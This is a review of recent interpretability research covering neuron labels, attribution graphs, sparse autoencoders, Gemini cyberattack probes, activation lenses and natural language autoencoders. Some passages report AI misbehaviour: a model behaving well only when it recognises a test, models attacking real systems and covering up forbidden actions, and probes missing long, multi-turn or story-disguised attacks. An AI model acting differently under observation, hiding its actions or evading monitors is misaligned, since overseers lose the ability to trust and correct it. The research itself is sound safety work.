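Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responded to tornadoes.

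AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that read the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulating the neuron from its description, where it was strongly active, repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, relative to an estimate of the most that could be repaired.
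- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results, because a rough topic label is often enough to rule out random text. Repairing damage is a better test, because it requires predicting from the description how strongly the neuron activates on each token, and it measures the effect on the model. The researchers could learn more by repeating this test on kinds of text they had not used to write the descriptions.

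Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as the latents of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, some about a password-cracking tool and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

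Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the list, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be fairly easy to label while dictionaries trained on the running list still mixed features together.

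### The number of neurons behind one prediction

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

This share fell with size in all four families of models without separate experts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose in the other three families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

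Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, which helps researchers who want to ignore the rest. But reproducing one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model this closely would still mean accounting for 286,000 neurons. Even if 90% of them had perfect labels, nearly 29,000 would not.

Researchers can answer many questions with far fewer neurons than they need to preserve every prediction, so the latter number is closer to an upper limit than to the size of a typical circuit. For example, to explain why a model chose a singular verb over a plural one, they need only the neurons that affect that choice. In Pythia-1B, the agreement circuit contained 18 neurons.

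inneratom-ai also questioned whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they appear. A neuron may seem to respond only to certain tokens because the router sends it little else. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on what the token is. However, they found that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of that model's active neurons, not 7.8%, once they count an extra expert that runs on every token.

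### Readable neurons and explained behaviour

Researchers disagree about what readable neurons would achieve, as the reaction to Cammarata's essay shows. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three critics' views. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study and now works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

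A model's behaviour depends on how its neurons interact. For example, a model might have one neuron for "the user asks for medical advice" and another for "the text is fiction". Even if both labels are perfect, they don't show whether the model gives a warning when both neurons are active. To find out, researchers have to trace how later layers use the two activations, or run the model on prompts that activate both.

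testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work on the online forum LessWrong, asks which prompts and documents the results came from, since success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes a simple minimum standard, that an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. It also suggests several kinds of text to try:

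- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated puzzle world
- random words strung together
- rare tokens known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later stages of training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

These tests would be demanding because people label a neuron using text on which they have already seen it active. The Titanic neuron might behave differently on random words, and we can't predict its response from its label. testingthewaters did not run the tests, so the objection is so far a request for evidence.

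There is already some evidence that neurons are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered.

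Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. A researcher could therefore use labels to understand what each neuron contributes, but to predict when the model will fail, they would also need to know how those contributions combine.

### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

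*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of networks that ARC published to test how well networks can be understood. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers studied in depth has 432, and they have not fully understood it.

The 432-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. In a shorter list, such as 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.9, the second-largest number is 0.9, so the answer is position 4. The network is *recurrent*, which means that it reads the numbers one at a time and updates the same 16 neurons after each:

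hₜ = ReLU(Ahₜ₋₁ + bxₜ)

where xₜ is the new number and hₜ holds the 16 activations. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the activations into ten scores, one for each position. The matrix A has 256 weights, b has 16 and the third set has 160, which makes 432.

The task is harder for the network than it looks, because it has to store the two largest numbers so far and their positions using only 16 activations. If a new number is larger than both, the previous largest becomes the second-largest, so the network has to keep that number's position.

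Hilton treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, deduced from its weights. This is ARC's standard of understanding, and it is much stricter than having a label for each neuron. Without any analysis, one might estimate an accuracy of 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from. A good explanation should show why the actual accuracy is so much higher.

ARC decides whether an understanding is complete by adding up the surprise that remains. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2^k contributes k bits. If a coin lands heads 20 times in a row, someone who assumes the coin is fair has 20 bits of surprise, but someone who has seen that it has two heads has none. The total for an explanation includes any unexplained coincidences in the weights and whatever is still surprising about the accuracy.

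Some surprise is acceptable because training selects networks that perform well. If someone tried about a million random networks (2^20) and kept the best, a one-in-a-million coincidence in its weights would need no further explanation. ARC therefore considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the bits of selection that produced it.

A more practical test compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute, as in ARC's work on random networks. Hilton would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major research breakthrough, and expects full understanding to be harder still. Hilton also thinks researchers have spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones.

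Neither rich inputs nor a large model can explain the difficulty here. Supporters of the diversity hypothesis might reply that nothing in such a narrow task would lead a network to learn features that people can name. That may be true, but memorisation is an unlikely cause, because there is no limit to the number of different lists the network can be given.

The AlgZoo results are compatible with Goodfire's. Tigges and colleagues tested whether a description predicts when a neuron is active and what happens without it, while ARC asks whether an explanation accounts for the whole network's accuracy. Someone might describe all 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network well and still be unable to calculate how often the network gives the right answer. Researchers could test whether neuron descriptions help explain a large model's accuracy by using them to predict how accurate the model will be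 on a new kind of prompt before running it on those prompts.

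## What the methods explain in large production models

Large production models receive inputs such as whole code repositories, long conversations and attempts to get around safeguards, a wider range than in any experiment described so far. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used interpretability methods on these models to explain individual answers, detect misuse and investigate unwanted behaviour.

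### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows which features led to a model's answer on one prompt, and how much each contributed. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. The circuit search on mixed addition and entity-binding prompts merged the mechanisms behind different prompts, which an attribution graph cannot do because it covers a single prompt.

To build a graph, researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a sparse dictionary that can replace all of the model's MLPs. At each layer, it reads the residual stream and activates a few features, which help reproduce the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, made up mostly of features that people can try to label.

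The replacement model makes mistakes, so researchers correct it for the prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention weights and add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected model gives the same output as the original. With the attention weights held constant, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. An open-source program, *circuit-tracer*, calculates these contributions for models with trained transcoders.

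Suppose an earlier feature has a strength of 2 and adds 0.6 per unit of strength to a later feature's input, so the arrow between them has a weight of 1.2. If another feature adds 0.5 and the error nodes add 0.9, the later feature's total input is 2.6. The sum is exact, but about 35% of it comes from error nodes, which have no label.

Researchers then remove the features that hardly affect the output, and label and group the rest. One graph, for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model, since a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without calculating it in the same way. Researchers test the hypothesis by changing a feature's strength in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended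 the line with a different word.

### What the graphs leave out

The couplet comes from a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic's researchers reported that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a graph would explain the model's response to prompts from ordinary use. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

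A second limitation is the replacement model's reliance on error nodes. Without them, the replacement model with the largest transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same most likely token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Error nodes make up the difference, but researchers have to calculate new ones for every prompt. A graph that depends heavily on them can therefore explain the model's answer to one prompt but gives little help in predicting its answers to others.

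Larger dictionaries reduce the error but have not come close to removing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that larger SAEs capture new concepts that were previously part of the error, so the error contains real content as well as noise. MLP neurons avoid the problem because they are part of the model.

Because the attention weights are copied, a graph also can't explain why a head attends to a particular token. After the tokens A B C A B, for example, a graph can show that information about C reached the last position, but not why the induction head attended to C, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head.

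Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. If each position's activations are a sum of features, the score for the match between a head's query and key splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · M dⱼ)

Here zᵢ and dᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the current position, zⱼ and dⱼ are those of a feature at the earlier position, and M combines the head's query and key weights. For the induction head, a large term might pair "this token is B" with "the previous token was B". This makes the explanation much longer. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 terms for every head and every pair of positions, although most may be small. Franco and colleagues also explained why a head attends where it does, by tracing signals in smaller models.

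### Sparse autoencoders on safety tasks

A monitor for harmful requests has to detect one property reliably, including on kinds of input that nobody has tested, but it doesn't need to explain every answer completely. DeepMind's interpretability team expected SAEs to be good at this. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it may learn an accidental pattern in its training data, such as the typical length of a harmful prompt. A probe restricted to a few latents with sensible labels has less opportunity to learn such patterns.

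*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the prediction was largely false. The team had published the main experiment, on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, in March 2025. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

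Absorption is one possible reason. If a general "harmful request" latent fails to activate on some harmful requests, the probe can use more specific latents to detect them, but only for the kinds of request in its training data. The general latent may also fail to activate on a new kind of request, and the probe will not have learned which specific latents to use instead.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They compared probes on 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few training examples, rare classes, wrong labels, and inputs that changed between training and testing. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions one counterexample, in which SAEs seemed better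 at detecting personal information but did worse when all the text was in English.

SAEs did no better at changing a model's behaviour in a case from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs could not improve on it. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, which would inflate the 8%, but DeepMind's team doubts that it did.

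These results concern properties that researchers had already thought of. For such properties, the DeepMind team now recommends building a dataset and training a simple probe. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, or a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap used as detectors fit this pattern. Classifiers with labelled examples usually beat them, but the neurons helped to show that most of the methods the researchers tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

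### Probes for prompts of a million tokens

Ordinary probes can fail badly too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reads Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations at one middle layer, gives every token a score and combines the scores into a single number. If that number exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as an attack.

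The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, including attacks of under 10,000 tokens, because activations for long prompts take up a lot of memory. They tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To make a long attack, they placed a harmful request before, after or between code repositories.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
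|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score for each attention head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two probes had missed only 14% and 10% of short attacks. A calculation with invented scores suggests why length matters. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 with 100 other tokens, well above a threshold of 0, but −0.999 with 900,000.

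Attention weights delay the problem but don't remove it. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens get 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one, so the weighted average falls from about 5 to −0.4.

Taking the highest score prevents this dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The ten-token windows are a compromise because a single odd token is less likely to raise a window's average above the threshold, while a harmful sentence still can.

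Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the windows, so the activations already contained the necessary information. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Either more varied data or a better way of combining scores was enough to fix this failure.

Neither fix solved the other problems. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although the training data included some of these. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. The attention probe with long prompts in its training did no better on the conversations, where it missed 29% of attacks, and it missed 36% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both suitable designs and training on diverse inputs, and that no method they tried comes close to resisting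 determined attackers.

The researchers also combined the error rates into one weighted score, in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. The simplest probe had a weighted error of only 6.2%, even though it missed nearly every long attack. The probe that caught every long attack scored worse, at 21.9%. The weighting is reasonable for a company whose users are mostly harmless, but someone who saw only the score would not know that a probe fails on nearly all inputs of one kind.

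Despite these weaknesses, the work informed the probes that DeepMind now uses in Gemini. The best of them had similar overall error to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though these comparisons are very uncertain.

### The Jacobian lens

Other tools are designed to show what a model is representing without a list of properties to look for. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it used the same directions as the last layer. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which first converts the middle layer's activation to the last layer's directions.

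The translation comes from derivatives. In *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, the matrix for layer l is

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

where h_l(t) is the activation at position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. Each entry of J records how much one number in the last layer changes, on average, when one number in layer l rises slightly. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J, rescale it, apply the output matrix and look at the words with the highest scores.

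These derivatives depend on the surrounding text in any one prompt. Averaging them over many positions and prompts should cancel the effects specific to one context and keep those that an activation has in most contexts. The replication used 1,000 varied prompts for each model.

In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey reported in Anthropic's research updates that very noisy derivatives at some positions corrupt the average. Suppose raising an activation by one unit raises the score for "Paris" by 1 at nine positions out of ten, but the derivative at the tenth is −20. The average is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the lens would show the activation lowering the score for "Paris". If one position in ten behaves this way throughout the data, averaging over more text would still give −1.1.

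Their revision, the *J++ lens*, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate J for each cluster. It then combines these matrices using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. It also calculates the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words, and these changes may account for some of the improvement.

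The result gives little support for the idea that code, conversation and fiction each need their own translation. The J++ lens still uses a single matrix for each layer and applies it to all text. The clusters helped by identifying data to leave out, whereas those of Rai and colleagues separated prompts that used different mechanisms. An equal-weight average over varied text can therefore fail because of a few bad positions, even if one translation would work for the rest.

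*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment of the original lens, concludes that the lens finds something significant inside models and helps make them safer. The review is more cautious about the paper's explanation of what the lens finds, an analogy with a theory of human consciousness, because it is easy to read too much into explanations that come after the results.

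### Translating activations into text

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words, which people still have to interpret. Some newer methods describe an activation in sentences. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using automatically generated questions and answers. Activation oracles, which Szablewski and colleagues used to look for planted behaviours, work similarly.

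Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that such training requires examples for which researchers already know what the activations contain. The training data is therefore narrow, and the method has to generalise to everything else.

Their alternative, the *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no answers and can use activations from any text.

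Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries of the text behind each activation, then penalised the first copy for drifting too far from its original style of writing. They measured quality as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

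The descriptions captured about 30% to 40% of the variation in activations after the training on summaries and 60% to 80% at the end, which still leaves 20% to 40% missing.

The descriptions also contain false statements. If a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

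Anyone can check a description's claim about a king in the prompt by reading the prompt. Claims about what a model has inferred but not written are more valuable, but there is no text to check them against. Reconstruction error gives some warning of false claims, and researchers can calculate it for any new activation without labels. But a description that names the right dynasty and the wrong king may still reconstruct the activation well, so a low error does not guarantee that every statement in the description is true.

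The researchers therefore checked important claims by other means. They returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

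In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The researchers checked whether the method can detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested by varying how much suspicion the inputs should raise. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the measurement tracks something real across these two kinds of input, but it doesn't show how often individual descriptions are right or whether the method would work on very different inputs.

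The most practical test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI agents with access to a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. The agents could succeed without the data that had made the model misaligned, and the autoencoder could be trained without it. An auditor of a normal model would also have to work without such data, although deliberately planted misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that developed by accident.

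### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

The teams behind much of this work no longer mainly aim to explain models completely. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable version of it in a current model and try the simplest methods first.

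The team gives two main reasons for the change. Models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and progress towards complete explanations, including the team's own, had been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but says it learned much more from testing SAEs on tasks.

Some of the obstacles to complete explanation that the team lists concern a model's inputs and use, such as long conversations and external tools. Others concern the networks themselves or the methods, such as superposition, the errors of dictionaries, and the tendency of other components to compensate when researchers disable one. The team doesn't rank these obstacles, so we can't tell from the list how much of the methods' shortfall is due to the richness of the data. The team's overall impression is that networks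 have some prominent structure that people can understand, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Existing methods have succeeded on the prominent structure but made little progress on the messy rules. Many of the results on arithmetic and attention heads fit this description.

One commenter on the post objected that important scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team still allows exploratory work, but with a time limit and a concrete test at the end. It also doesn't rule out that complete explanation would succeed with more time and investment.

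Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months and on new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that developers need to investigate what led Claude and other models to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

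Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring its models in production, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also avoid some of these difficulties by training models to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can trace a circuit by hand.

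One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has one signal that marks where a quotation mark is and another for whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

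These models require roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. The researchers also wrote the tasks by hand, and each had a simple answer. The results therefore show that sparse connections make narrow tasks easier to explain, but they don't show whether the same is true of a model's behaviour on ordinary code. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped more in models with fewer nonzero weights, which is a reason for caution.

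Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used an approach that needs far fewer resources and applied it to general text. The team at Guide Labs first compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. They trained their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to predict these labels as well as the text.

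The concepts enter the calculation just before the output. An ordinary transformer produces an activation, and an extra module rewrites it as a sum of known concepts, other learned directions without labels, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token then splits exactly into the same parts:

logit = known concepts + unlabelled directions + remainder

For example, a token's logit of 5.0 might be the sum of 2.5 from "medicine", 1.0 from other known concepts, 1.2 from the unlabelled directions and 0.3 from the remainder. Unlike SAE features, the concepts are part of the model, so removing "medicine" lowers the logit by exactly 2.5 if everything else stays the same.

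The extra module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison between models with and without the module is better evidence of how much readability reduces performance, because the open models also had more training.

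In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported no signs that readable models would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. Steerling-8B weakens that objection considerably, though at eight billion parameters it is still far smaller than a leading model.

Madsen and colleagues also found that larger training runs made the models more readable by all their measures. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied less on the remainder. This agrees with the view that better-trained networks can be easier to read, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect, because this training explicitly rewarded the model for learning concepts that people had words for.

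The decomposition also covers only the last step. It can show that "medicine" raised the score of a word, but not how the earlier layers, which contain most of the parameters, detected that the text was about medicine. If the model confuses a novel about a doctor with a request for medical advice, the graph of concepts and logits will show the confusion but not its cause. Rich data can also contain rare ideas that are missing from the list of 33,000 concepts. These have to go into the unlabelled directions or the remainder, where researchers need the other methods to interpret them.
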